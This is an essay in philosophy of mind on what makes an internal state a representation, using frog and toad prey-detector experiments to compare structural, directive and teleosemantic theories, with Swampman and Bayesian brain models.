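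The requirement that a state be able to occur without its target is hard to apply to the frog. If the fibres represent flies, they meet it, because they also fire at pellets. If they represent small dark moving things, they fail it, because in the worked example they never fire without one. So we have to know what the fibres represent before we can use the test, which was supposed to determine whether they represent anything.

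Constancy avoids this problem but leaves unclear how different two stimuli have to be. A cup seen from one millimetre further away is, strictly speaking, a new stimulus. If such small differences count, even the earliest stages of vision respond in the same way to different stimuli, and their states would all count as representations. Burge speaks of "significant" variation and accepts that there are borderline cases.

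A stricter version requires that the system can use the state *offline*, with no input from the target. People do this when they plan a holiday, or count the windows of their flat while abroad. It is hard to see how they could do this without something inside them standing in for what is absent, and Morgan thinks it reasonable to call whatever explains these abilities a representation. The frog's fibres show no sign of working this way.

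Offline use, meaning use without sensory contact with the target, is good evidence of representation, but it is a doubtful requirement. Walkers usually consult a map with the landmarks in view, and it is still a map. Mamak and Miłkowski reject the strict requirement because a state that stays in contact with its target through the senses can still function as a representation.

It is also not enough for an internal state to run independently of the outside world. Most animals have an internal clock that daylight keeps in step with the 24-hour day. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has a clock with a period of 47 hours. This clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't keep time with anything outside the fish, so there is nothing it could represent correctly or incorrectly.

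### Maps, models and cheap correspondences

A map differs from a smoke alarm in that the relations among its parts match relations among the places they stand for. You can lay a ruler on the paper and find a distance that you have never walked. A *structural representation* is an internal state that works in this way. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend the idea with four conditions, which they take mainly from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski:

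1. **Structural correspondence.** Relations within the state mirror relations within its target.
2. **Action guidance.** The system uses that correspondence to deal with the target.
3. **Decouplability.** The system can use the state offline, as a rat does if it plans a route before setting out.
4. **Detectable error.** The system can register a mismatch between the state and the target, and correct it.

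Lee and Calder think that anything meeting all four conditions is a representation, but they allow that there may be other ways to represent. Piccinini (2022) gives a similar list in *Situated Neural Representations*, but adds that signals from the target must be able to activate the state.

A *homomorphism* is the usual way to make "correspondence" precise. It is a mapping that pairs each element of one system with an element of another, so that whenever elements of the first stand in a certain relation, their partners stand in a matching relation. For example, the lengths of a tree's shadow correspond to the heights of the sun, since a longer shadow always goes with a lower sun.

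Homomorphisms are too common to be enough for representation. A map of the New York subway has the same pattern of connections as the subway, but it may also share that pattern with some group of neurons in your brain, which it doesn't represent. The intentions of mapmakers and passengers settle what a paper map represents. Nobody has such intentions about the map in a rat's head, so if that map represents anything, something else must settle what it represents.

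Ramsey suggests that what a map represents depends on what scientists are trying to explain. If they want to know how the rat gets home, the map represents the rat's surroundings. Morgan objects that, on this view, the rat's map had no definite content until somebody studied rats. He prefers the view of the American psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, who counts a correspondence as representation only if the target causes the changes in the state that keep the two matched, and the state guides the animal's behaviour towards that target. The subway does not cause changes in your neurons that keep them matched to it, so their accidental resemblance to it does not count.

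On this answer, only the homomorphism distinguishes structural representations from Dretske's receptors, which also respond to a condition in the world and guide behaviour towards it. Morgan argues that receptors have a homomorphism too. The activity of a fruit fly's temperature neurons rises and falls with the temperature, so relations among levels of activity match relations among temperatures. Even a detector that is either on or off has a very simple homomorphism with two states, just as a car's oil light still measures something, though more coarsely than the fuel gauge.

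Gallistel and Dretske both accept internal clocks as representations. Plants also have internal clocks and use them in much the same way as animals do, so if having such a clock is enough to represent, plants represent the time of day. Morgan is willing to accept this. He concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing, that both may be representations, and that neither is distinctively mental, so whatever allows us to remember and imagine must involve something more. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are simply analog representations, a family that includes liquid thermometers.

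Facchin uses a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that some receptors satisfy even Gładziejewski's four conditions. Since receptors are only causal mediators, he concludes that structural representations are too, and that the job description challenge remains unmet.

Someone who is more confident that maps in the head are representations than that thermostats are not will side with Morgan, and those with the opposite priorities will side with Facchin. Against Morgan, a defender of structural representation can point out that a plant probably can't run its clock offline, so the clock does not meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Facchin's argument is harder to answer because it covers all four. A defender would have to show that his receptors do not meet them all, or accept that a receptor that does is a representation. The second reply seems reasonable,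 since a receptor that an animal could use offline and correct when it was wrong would be very unlike a firing pin. Artiga (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Understanding Structural Representations* that the notion of structural representation has several readings, and that on each of them it is unclear whether it can do what its supporters want.

### What structure adds

Receptors and maps both carry information, so Mann investigates the advantage of having a map by measuring the information in signs that have parts. Suppose eight people, A to H, all differ in height, and the sign AB means "A is taller than B". There are 56 possible signs. If all are equally likely, each carries log₂ 56, or about 5.81 bits. Learning which two letters are in the sign, but not their order, narrows the 56 possibilities to two and so gives you log₂ 28, or about 4.81 bits. The order supplies the remaining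 bit, so a relation inside the sign carries a measurable amount of information about a relation in the world.

Mann applies the same reasoning to maps. If a map has four regions and you already know that two are red and two are blue, six maps are possible. Learning that one red region is to the upper left of the other leaves only two, so you gain log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

This shows that Shannon's measure applies to maps as well as to detectors. It also shows that the advantage of structure can't be information, because we could replace the 56 two-letter signs with 56 arbitrary squiggles and each would still carry 5.81 bits.

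A more promising suggestion is that structure makes information easier to use. Adding a town to a map fixes its distance from every other town at once, whereas a list of distances would need a new entry for each. Mann finds that this intuition does not yet have formal support. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, and they generally expect a problem's class not to depend on its format. Saving one resource also tends to require more of another. A machine that compares two numbers by weighing particles is fast, but it would have to be enormous to compare very large numbers that are close together. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, suggest that structure might make an intractable problem tractable. Mann's argument counts against this and in favour of comparing how efficiently particular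 methods solve the same problem.

Mamak and Miłkowski look for the advantage in how many correspondences a brain can use at once. They define a correspondence as a relation between two ways of sorting things. When software reads a typed page, one scheme sorts the marks on the paper by letter and another sorts the stored characters by digital code. The two correspond perfectly if a mark is an "e" exactly when the character stored for it has the code for "e", and likewise for every other letter. A correspondence may also be partial, as when the software mistakes a smudged "e" for a "c". The same brain activity can belong to several schemes, for example one for shape and another for motion, and a system that uses more than one can check them against each other.

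Their main example is *representational similarity analysis*. Researchers record the brain's response to each of many pictures, calculate how different each pair of responses is, and compare the table of differences with one from another brain or a model. Responses to animate things tend to resemble one another more than they resemble responses to inanimate things, and the groupings in humans and macaques overlap substantially.

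Mamak and Miłkowski admit that this does not show that the brain itself uses the groupings. This matters because a partial correspondence, in their sense, needs to hold for only some of the items, which makes such correspondences even easier to find than homomorphisms. Their account therefore depends almost entirely on the mechanisms that use the information and detect errors in it, and they advise anyone who suspects a representation to look there.

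### Commands and triggers

So far the question has been when a state represents how things are. Neuroscientists also attribute commands to the brain, and a command is about what to do. Ward calls states that shape what a system does *directive*, and asks when they are representations. Familiar directive representations outside the brain include blueprints and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport scanner.

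Ward calls the directive counterpart of a receptor a *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. When the heart contracts, blood carries oxygen around the body, but the contraction is not an instruction to the blood. Similarly, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. Ward denies that the firing represents the command "contract!", because it can produce the contraction in only one way, by releasing a chemical where the nerve meets the muscle.

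By contrast, the same state of the premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements, can lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, from different starting positions, and with adjustments if the object is slippery. Ward thinks this state represents grasping because that explains how the monkey reliably achieves the same outcome when the movements needed vary. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

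She proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep you balanced while you throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they help with many other actions in the same way. The state does not have to have actually produced different behaviours. If a monkey has always grasped in one way, but the same state would have led it to use other fingers after an injury, the state still counts.

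This is a kind of decoupling, but of the state from the behaviour instead of from the stimulus. It resembles Bennett's unity condition, which allowed us to explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs only when the animal pursues one end by various means. Ward applies a similar thought to a single internal state. A cell in the frog's brain that can only set off one fixed snap of the tongue is a trigger. If the cell could get the fly into the frog's mouth by making the frog turn, step forward or snap, depending on where the fly was, it would be a candidate for representing that outcome.

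Ward distinguishes her view from one she attributes to the philosopher Carolyn Price, on which what matters is that a movement serves different purposes on different occasions. A bacterium's tail may help it find food at one time and escape danger at another, but this doesn't show how the bacterium controls its tail, because a very simple mechanism might produce the same movement in both cases.

Whether a state counts as a representation also depends on how finely we divide behaviours. A motor neuron meets its muscle at several places, so one could say it has several ways of causing a contraction. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If these count as different behaviours, then triggers become representations. Ward considers two replies but does not choose between them. One is that the purpose of the explanation settles which differences matter, but then a state may be a representation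 for one purpose and not for another. The other is that two behaviours differ only if a consumer treats them differently, which she admits may be circular.

Another worry is that scientists speak of motor commands in many cases that would fail Ward's test. Ward accepts this. She thinks researchers use the word "represent" too freely and need a criterion for when not to use it. Whether they should adopt hers depends partly on whether someone can solve the problem of how to divide up behaviours. Until then, two scientists could apply her criterion to the same neuron and reach different answers.

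## Teleosemantics: content from biological function

Dretske's "cow" state could misrepresent a horse as a cow because learning had given it the function of indicating cows. *Teleosemantics*, the family of theories that tie content to biological function, builds on this idea. Its supporters disagree about which functions matter, and so about what a frog or toad represents when it goes after prey.

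### What a trait is for

A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only pumping is its function. The *selected-effect* theory explains the difference by history. A trait's function is what earlier traits of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve them. Hearts that pumped well helped their owners survive and reproduce, but a silent heart would have done this as well as a noisy one. Following the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, Collier (2018) says in *Seeing Past Causes* that there was selection *of* hearts that thump, but selection *for* pumping.

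According to an early version of the theory by the philosopher Larry Wright, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. Wright came to accept a counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a man grips a pole and the current that runs through him stops him from letting go. The current results from his grip and explains why he is still gripping, but conducting electricity is not the function of the grip. The philosopher Karen Neander instead defined an organ's function in terms of natural selection, as whatever organs of that type did for the fitness of the animal's ancestors that caused the genes behind the organ to be selected. Other writers have added that only fairly recent selection counts, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying.

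On this theory, a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A pineal gland that has stopped secreting melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what ancestral glands did. A healthy organ can also fail because of its surroundings, as lungs do under water. An animal's internal states can fail to perform their functions in the same two ways, and teleosemantic theories such as Dretske's explain misrepresentation as this kind of failure.

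Teleosemanticists often call functions "normative", but they mean only that something can fail to perform its function, as when a heart fails to pump, and not that anyone ought to do anything. Most also think functions can come from kinds of selection other than evolution, such as learning.

### The toad and the moving strip

Philosophers have mostly argued about a simplified description of the frog, but there is better evidence about the common toad, which the German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues began to study in the 1960s.

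Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, analysed experiments in which twenty toads watched black shapes move against a white background. The first shape was a square with 2.5 mm sides, placed 70 mm from the toad's eye. The experimenters stretched one side to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its original length. They called a strip that moved along its long axis a "worm", and the same strip moving across that axis an "antiworm". They moved each shape around the toad at 20 degrees a second and counted how many times a minute the toad turned towards it. A toad turns towards its prey before it approaches and snaps, so the turns show what it treats as prey.

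The toads preferred worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned to it. To measure the preference, Ewert and colleagues used the formula

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the average response to a worm and A the average response to the same strip as an antiworm. If a toad turned 30 times a minute to the worm and 10 times to the antiworm, D would be 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that it responded only to the worm.

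They then compared the toads' behaviour with recordings from single nerve cells in paralysed toads that were watching similar shapes. The cells were in the retina, in the optic tectum (the part of the midbrain where much of the retina's output arrives), or in the neighbouring pretectal region. For each class of cell, they calculated the correlation between the curve of firing against strip length and the curve for turning, with 1 being a perfect match.

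| Class of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Match for antiworms | Match for worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Pretectal region | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six classes match the behaviour equally well for worms, so they differ only in how well they match it for antiworms. The T5(2) cells match best, but only slightly better than the R2 cells, and each curve is based on only five lengths. The correlations alone therefore don't show that T5(2) cells control the turning. Ewert and colleagues also stressed that T5(2) cells are selective but not specific to worms, since they respond moderately to squares.

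Later experiments give better evidence. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm entered the part of the visual field that a T5(2) cell responds to, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. An antiworm produced one or two spikes, and the toad sat still. Schürg-Pfeiffer's *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* also reports that prey objects activate these cells best.

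The pretectal region normally inhibits the tectum. After Ewert's group destroyed part of it, the cells fired strongly at worms and antiworms alike, and the toads treated any moving object as prey. Electrically stimulating the tectal layer that contains the T5(2) cells made toads turn or snap when there was nothing to catch.

Toads show the preference for worms after metamorphosis without any experience of catching prey, which suggests that natural selection produced it. But learning can change it. Toads that have eaten from a person's hand become less selective.

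Ewert prefers to call the cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors", because their firing measures how likely a shape is to belong to the category that toads treat as prey. That category also includes black strips in a laboratory, so the name leaves open what the cells represent.

### What the consumer needed

Ruth Millikan's theory requires a producer that makes a representation and a consumer that uses it, and selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together. In the toad, the visual system is the producer, the firing of T5(2) neurons is the representation, and the mechanisms for turning and snapping are the consumer.

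1. Ask what the consumer is for. The toad's prey-catching mechanisms are for getting food, because selection preserved them for feeding earlier toads.
2. Look at the past occasions on which they succeeded, and ask how. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way of working. The capital letter is a warning that it need not be the usual way.
3. Ask how the firing had to match the world on those occasions for success to follow. There had to be food where the toad snapped.

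So the firing means that there is toad food at that place now. The place is part of the content because different cells respond to different parts of the visual field, and the toad turns or snaps accordingly. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates such systematic matching with a honeybee's dance for other bees. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, and a longer waggle to nectar further off.

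The toads also needed oxygen and gravity, but it would be odd to say that the firing represents them. Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that only conditions specific to the firing count, and there is just as much oxygen when the cells are silent. Neander raised a harder problem. A fly does a frog no good if the fly is infected or a crow is standing nearby, so does the frog's state mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the visual system picked up signals carrying such information, and it does not. The answer is plausible, but it makes the content depend on what the visual system can pick up as well as on what the consumer needs.

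The philosopher Paul Pietroski argued that the theory can attribute the wrong thoughts to an animal. He imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures among whom a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The mutants enjoy the state, so every dawn they climb a hill to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Pietroski objected that the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that they would eagerly join the snorf if you planted a red flag among them.

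Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never think about food, because nutritiousness is invisible. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. Price's argument would be good if we ascribed content only to make behaviour look sensible, but liking red is also a reason to climb a hill, and it predicts how the kimu would respond to the flag.

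Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a more general formula. Suppose a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B brings about E. The end is the consumer's specific function, which is narrower than survival and reproduction. The heart's specific function, for example, is to pump blood, and it fulfils that function even if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. For the toad, the formula gives the content *food*, as Millikan's does.

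In animals that have desires, a desire sets the goal. If a hungry person goes to the fridge for food, the belief behind the trip is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip would succeed if that were true. But the trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and what the person can do. Papineau therefore assigns success conditions to sets of beliefs, and finds the content of one belief by comparing the sets that contain it. Even then, true beliefs don't guarantee success, which also requires conditions, such as normal gravity, that the person may have no beliefs about.

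### What the senses respond to

Neander looks at how a state comes about instead of how the animal uses it. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. A sensory system has the function of responding to something if selection favoured it for letting that thing cause a particular state in it. The state represents whatever the system is supposed to respond to in this way. More exactly, a sensory state R represents C if

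1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured responses to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light, it did so because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition explains why the toad's state is about an object in front of it rather than the light on its retina. Responding to certain patterns of light helped toads because it meant responding to certain objects.

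Selection can only favour sensitivities that some animals have. T5(2) cells are sensitive to an object's size, shape and direction of movement, but not to its food value. So responding to food cannot be their function, even though food explains why the sensitivity was useful. Their content is something like *small elongated thing moving lengthwise*, at a particular place. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* sums up her reasoning in two principles: a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and later processing must extract the content from the retinas.

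The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* shows how this view differs from Millikan's. The worm tastes bad to toads, but according to Collier it sets off the T5(2) cells and the toad tries to catch it. If the cells represent food, they misrepresent the worm. If they represent small elongated things moving lengthwise, they represent it correctly, and any mistake the toad makes lies elsewhere.

This leaves fewer errors than one might expect, since a healthy toad that snaps at a black strip is not misrepresenting it. But when toads with damage to the pretectal region go after an antiworm, their cells misrepresent it, because selection did not favour those cells for responding to antiworms. Cells that fire because of an electrode are also in error if no small elongated thing is moving in the right place. Kimu are wrong if they go into the state in front of something that is not red.

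Neander's main argument is that the contents her theory assigns fit the science of vision. Theories of vision generally hold that the brain works out an object's visible features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is edible. A theory on which the toad represents only *food* skips this stage. But Neander's insistence on causes may be too strict. Todd Ganson points out that people judge distance by cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. Egan accepts Neander's account of what the toad's cells respond to, but argues in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (2022) that the explanation of the toad's vision would be the same whatever the cells' history.

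### Outcomes that persist

Shea doubts that most brains contain consumers that could fix content. Brain areas are connected in loops and by routes that bypass one another, so there may be no single part that uses a signal and turns it into behaviour. He starts instead from what the whole system achieves. The outcomes that matter for content meet two conditions. The system must produce them in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and some process must have stabilised them, so that their past effects help to explain why the system still produces them. That process may be natural selection or learning from feedback, or the outcome may have helped the organism to stay alive. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes just meets it.

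The content then comes from the relation between the system's internal states and its surroundings that most directly explains how it achieves such outcomes. This relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, as in a rat's hippocampus, where place cells that respond to neighboring locations tend to be active together. If the rat uses this pattern to choose short routes, the pattern represents distances, because its match with real distances explains why the routes are short.

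Shea lists candidate contents for a cell that makes a frog dart out its tongue at a certain spot, including *little black thing*, *fly* and *nutritious flying object*. As a rough test, he suggests asking which correlation, if it were stronger, would most improve the system's chance of achieving the outcome.

The test can be applied to the detector described earlier, which fired at 80 flies and 20 pellets. Its firing already correlates perfectly with small dark moving things, yet the frog still swallows pellets. If the firing correlated better with food, the frog would ignore the pellets and more of its snaps would feed it. A closer correlation with flies in particular would not help if the frog also eats other insects, because it would miss those meals. *Good for the frog* is too general to explain how snapping at one spot in the air feeds the frog. These results point to the content *nutritious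 flying object*, at that spot. For a toad, whose prey mostly crawls, the counterpart would be *nutritious moving thing*.

The three contents agree about ordinary prey, but they come apart in unusual cases.

| What happens when the toad's cells fire | *Food* | *Small elongated thing moving lengthwise* | *Nutritious moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible worm crawls past | Right | Right | Right |
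| A black strip moves lengthwise | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The toad has brain damage, and someone drags an edible worm past sideways | Right | Wrong | Right |
| An electrode sets off the cells while a dead, edible worm lies at the spot | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The toad has brain damage, and a black strip moves sideways | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

### Content indeterminacy

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that biological function cannot determine content. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that flies and small dark moving things always occurred together where frogs evolved.

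1. According to teleosemantics, what the cells represent depends on what selection favoured them for detecting.
2. Suppose that in the toad's past, all food was small, elongated and moving lengthwise, and all such things were food.
3. Then a toad that caught one always caught the other, and it did just as well under either description.
4. So selection did not favour detecting one rather than the other.
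5. So nothing makes it true that the cells represent one rather than the other.

The step from 3 to 4 is doubtful, because two things can always occur together and still have different effects. All the hearts that pumped also thumped, yet we can say that selection favoured the pumping. Neander points out that, of the prey's shape and food value, only the shape caused the cells to fire. Millikan points out that only the food value kept the toad alive.

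Both points are true, which raises a more serious problem. Neander described a population of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could move to higher ground, where richer grass nourished them better. Each step contributed to selection. In the toad, selection likewise favoured the cells both because they responded to a certain shape and because this led the toad to food. Neander and Millikan pick different links in one causal chain, and the chain itself does not show which link is the content.

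One response is to look for something that unites the links. Nicholas Agar includes them all in the content, so that the frog represents *small, dark, moving frog food*. Martínez argues that the frog represents the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, so the content is something like *fly*. Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory and extends it to states that don't represent natural kinds. The extension is needed for the toad because the animals that Ewert lists as having the right shape and movement include beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, which do not form a natural kind.

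Collier says that the cells represent both worm-like things and prey, because they have the function of varying with both. The first content explains how the visual circuit works, and the second explains why it makes sense for the toad to snap. This fits the way Ewert describes the cells. But on this view, when a toad snaps at a black strip, one content is accurate and the other is not, so we can't simply ask whether the toad got it wrong.

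Shea thinks that a theory should assign only as much determinacy as the system's behaviour warrants. His account narrows the candidate contents but sometimes leaves more than one, which he considers appropriate for simple systems. Others defend indeterminacy more directly. Dennett finds it harmless in cases like the frog's. Papineau used to think that representations in animals without beliefs and desires have no determinate content, but he has since dropped this view. Karl Bergman argues that the frog's indeterminacy is mild, more like the vagueness of "bald" than like meaninglessness. He also thinks that this indeterminacy explains why philosophers still disagree about the frog, and that there are good reasons to expect it not to extend to human beliefs.

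If these philosophers are right, there can still be misrepresentation, as the last row of the table suggests. When a damaged toad goes after a black strip moving sideways, its state is wrong on all three contents, so we can call it an error without choosing between them. Where the state is wrong on some contents but not others, there may be no fact about whether the toad was wrong. This seems acceptable for a toad, but would be hard to accept in the case of a person who says that there is food in the fridge. Egan concludes instead that the scientist's interests settle the content.

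### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical duplicate of himself, formed when particles collide by pure accident. In the usual telling, lightning strikes a swamp and creates the duplicate, called Swampman. He goes home, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, and nobody designed him or copied him from Davidson. If functions come from past selection, nothing in his brain has a function. If content comes from functions, his thoughts are not about anything, and he has no beliefs about the philosophy he seems to discuss. Many people find this conclusion incredible.

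Consciousness strengthens the objection. If whether someone is conscious depends only on their present physical state, then Swampman can have a sensation of red. It will seem to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske answers that consciousness depends on more than the body's present state. Neander and Papineau allow that Swampman might be conscious but deny that consciousness requires real intentionality.

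Millikan and Neander reply to the main objection by comparing intentionality to water. Water is H₂O, so there could be no water made of anything else, although people could easily imagine it before they knew chemistry. In the same way, on their view, there could be no Swampman with beliefs, although we can imagine one. They hold that the hidden nature of intentionality is a matter of history, as it is for some biological categories such as offspring: a perfect replica of your daughter that formed in a swamp would not be your offspring.

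Millikan adds that we can predict what people will do because they share a history of selection. Shea objects that our predictions about Swampman would be just as good. This suggests that the predictions rest on something Swampman and Davidson have in common, which cannot be their history.

Papineau offers another defense, which limits the theory to the actual world, where he holds that intentional states are states with a certain history of selection. An imaginary being could perhaps have intentional states without such a history, but that would not make the theory false of us. Peter Schulte objects that granting this means giving up the attempt to say what intentionality is. The objection is a good one if teleosemantics is meant to explain what makes any state a representation, but it matters less if the aim is only to explain what gives the toad's cells their content.

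In reply, Shea explains why history should matter. We appeal to representations to explain why a creature succeeds in dealing with its surroundings. When Swampman first appears, none of his behaviour counts as success or failure, so there is nothing for content to explain. But once he starts to act in ways that keep him alive, and to learn from what happens, these processes stabilise some of his behaviour. On Shea's theory he can then have representations, without millions of years of evolution.

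That makes the strange conclusion much easier to accept but does not remove it. If Swampman ducks to avoid a falling branch in his first second, most people would say that he succeeded because he saw the branch, but Shea has to deny that he represented it. A theorist who wants to avoid this result could use a theory of function that does not depend on history. Bence Nanay, for example, says that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions from the start, but critics have attacked Nanay's theory heavily.

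### Accuracy and biological success

Tyler Burge argues that accuracy and biological success are different norms. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce, whether or not an accurate state caused it. So even a complete account of what makes the toad's cells useful would not explain what makes them accurate. Burge also objects that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria.

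The two do not always coincide, and Papineau considers false alarms as one example. Suppose that vervet monkeys give their "eagle" call even for fast-moving clouds and low aeroplanes, so that most of the calls are false. This may be a good arrangement, because looking up at a cloud wastes only a moment, while missing an eagle can be fatal. But a false call does not perform its function, because looking up at a cloud does the monkey no good. The call's function is to produce the benefit that comes on the few occasions when there is an eagle, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though most sperm never do.

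An animal can also succeed by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that it believes has water in it. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and satisfies its thirst, even though its belief was false. Papineau answers that the belief did not perform its specific function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, an insect might survive because its camouflage delights a child whose laughter frightens away a bird, but the camouflage would not have done its job of hiding the insect from the bird.

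This is the best reply to Burge, because it shows that teleosemantics does not equate accuracy with doing well. The theory assigns a function to the state itself, and the animal may do well or badly for other reasons. A toad whose cells fire at a real worm may miss it, or be eaten by a bird first, but the cells are still accurate. Neander's theory separates accuracy from doing well even further, since it implies that a healthy toad's cells are accurate about a black strip moving lengthwise, which does not benefit the toad.

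Beliefs that help *because* they are false are harder to explain. Suppose sick people recover more often if they overestimate their chances, and selection has favoured overestimating for this reason. The belief "I will probably recover" would then do what selection preserved it for even when it is false. A teleosemanticist could reply that the belief gets its content from its parts, the concepts of recovery and probability, which also occur in other beliefs that help people only if they are true. This would work if most uses of the concepts are of that kind, but it requires an account of how the parts get their content. Teleosemantics does not yet have a complete one, especially for concepts such as *democracy* and *quark*, which are remote from anything our ancestors needed to survive.

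Shea holds that a correct representation helps explain why a system succeeds and an incorrect one why it fails. He does not try to derive the norm of accuracy from the norm of function. He can agree with Burge that accuracy and success are different things, since one could not explain the other if they were the same.

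## Does Bayesian behaviour show that the brain encodes probabilities?

Ewert took the firing of the toad's T5(2) cells as a measure of how likely a shape is to be prey. Many neuroscientists similarly claim that brains in general hold probabilities for different states of the world and update them by Bayes' rule. Much of the evidence is that people behave roughly as the rule recommends. But something might behave as if it held probabilities without holding any, so Searle's question about beliefs applies here too.

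### Three ways to reach the same answer

Suppose an animal is judging how far away its burrow is. Past experience suggests about 10 metres, with a variance of 4. (Variance measures how widely the possible values spread. Its square root, here 2 metres, is the standard deviation.) The animal then gets a visual reading of 16 metres, with a variance of 2. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' theorem gives

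p(h | e) ∝ p(e | h) × p(h).

Here p(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood*, p(e | h), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The result, p(h | e), is the *posterior*. If the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, the best estimate is an average in which each source counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance:

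(10/4 + 16/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 10.5 / 0.75 = 14.

The posterior has a variance of 1/0.75, or about 1.3, so the two sources together are more reliable than either one.

A second animal always moves two thirds of the way from 10 to whatever it reads. It also answers 14, but it represents no probabilities. If fog raises the variance of the reading to 4, the two sources should get equal weight and the best estimate is 13, but the second animal still answers 14. A third animal has learned by trial and error to move two thirds of the way in clear air and half of the way in fog, so it gets both cases right with a table of two entries.

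| Variance of the reading | Best estimate | Fixed rule | Learned table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clear air) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 (fog) | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 12 (thick fog, never met before) | 11.5 | 14 | No entry |

Behaviour can therefore show that an animal takes reliability into account, and testing it at a new level of reliability can show that it is not just repeating learned responses. Behaviour alone does not show how the animal takes reliability into account. An animal that used a formula to turn the thickness of the fog directly into a weight could pass every test in the table.

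### Sight and touch

In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès examine a well-known experiment published by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks in 2002. Four people judged which of two ridges was taller, one of them a standard ridge 55 mm high. They felt the ridges through force-feedback devices on a finger and thumb, and saw them as patterns of dots in depth. The experimenters made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels of noise.

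They first tested each sense alone and measured the difference in height at which people judged the taller ridge to be taller 84% of the time. For touch this threshold was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight it rose from 4% with no noise to 20% with the most. A threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate, so the squared thresholds can stand in for variances:

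weight on sight = T²(touch) / (T²(sight) + T²(touch)).

The formula gives a weight of about 0.82 for sight with no noise and about 0.15 with the most.

In the main trials people saw and felt a ridge at the same time, and the two heights secretly differed by up to 6 mm. As the noise increased, people's judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt one, roughly as the predicted weights implied. Their thresholds with both senses were also close to the predicted ones, which were lower than those for either sense alone.

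The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so no single fixed weight could produce this result. Participants got no feedback, so they could not have learned a table during the experiment, though they could have learned one earlier, from a lifetime of looking at things while holding them. Ernst and Banks pointed out that a brain could combine sight and touch this way without calculating any variances. Some neurons might respond most to particular seen heights and others to particular felt heights. Noise would spread the visual activity over more neurons. If the brain multiplied the two patterns together, the product would peak nearer to the sharper one.

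Colombo and Seriès conclude that the Bayesian model is, for now, a tool for predicting performance and does not describe a mechanism, a view called *instrumentalism* about the model. One of their reasons is that experiments like this one compare people with an ideal observer and do not investigate what happens between input and response. Another is that the experimenters chose parts of the model for mathematical convenience. Ernst and Banks assumed that people had no prior expectations about the ridges and that the penalty for an error grows with its square, but they measured neither.

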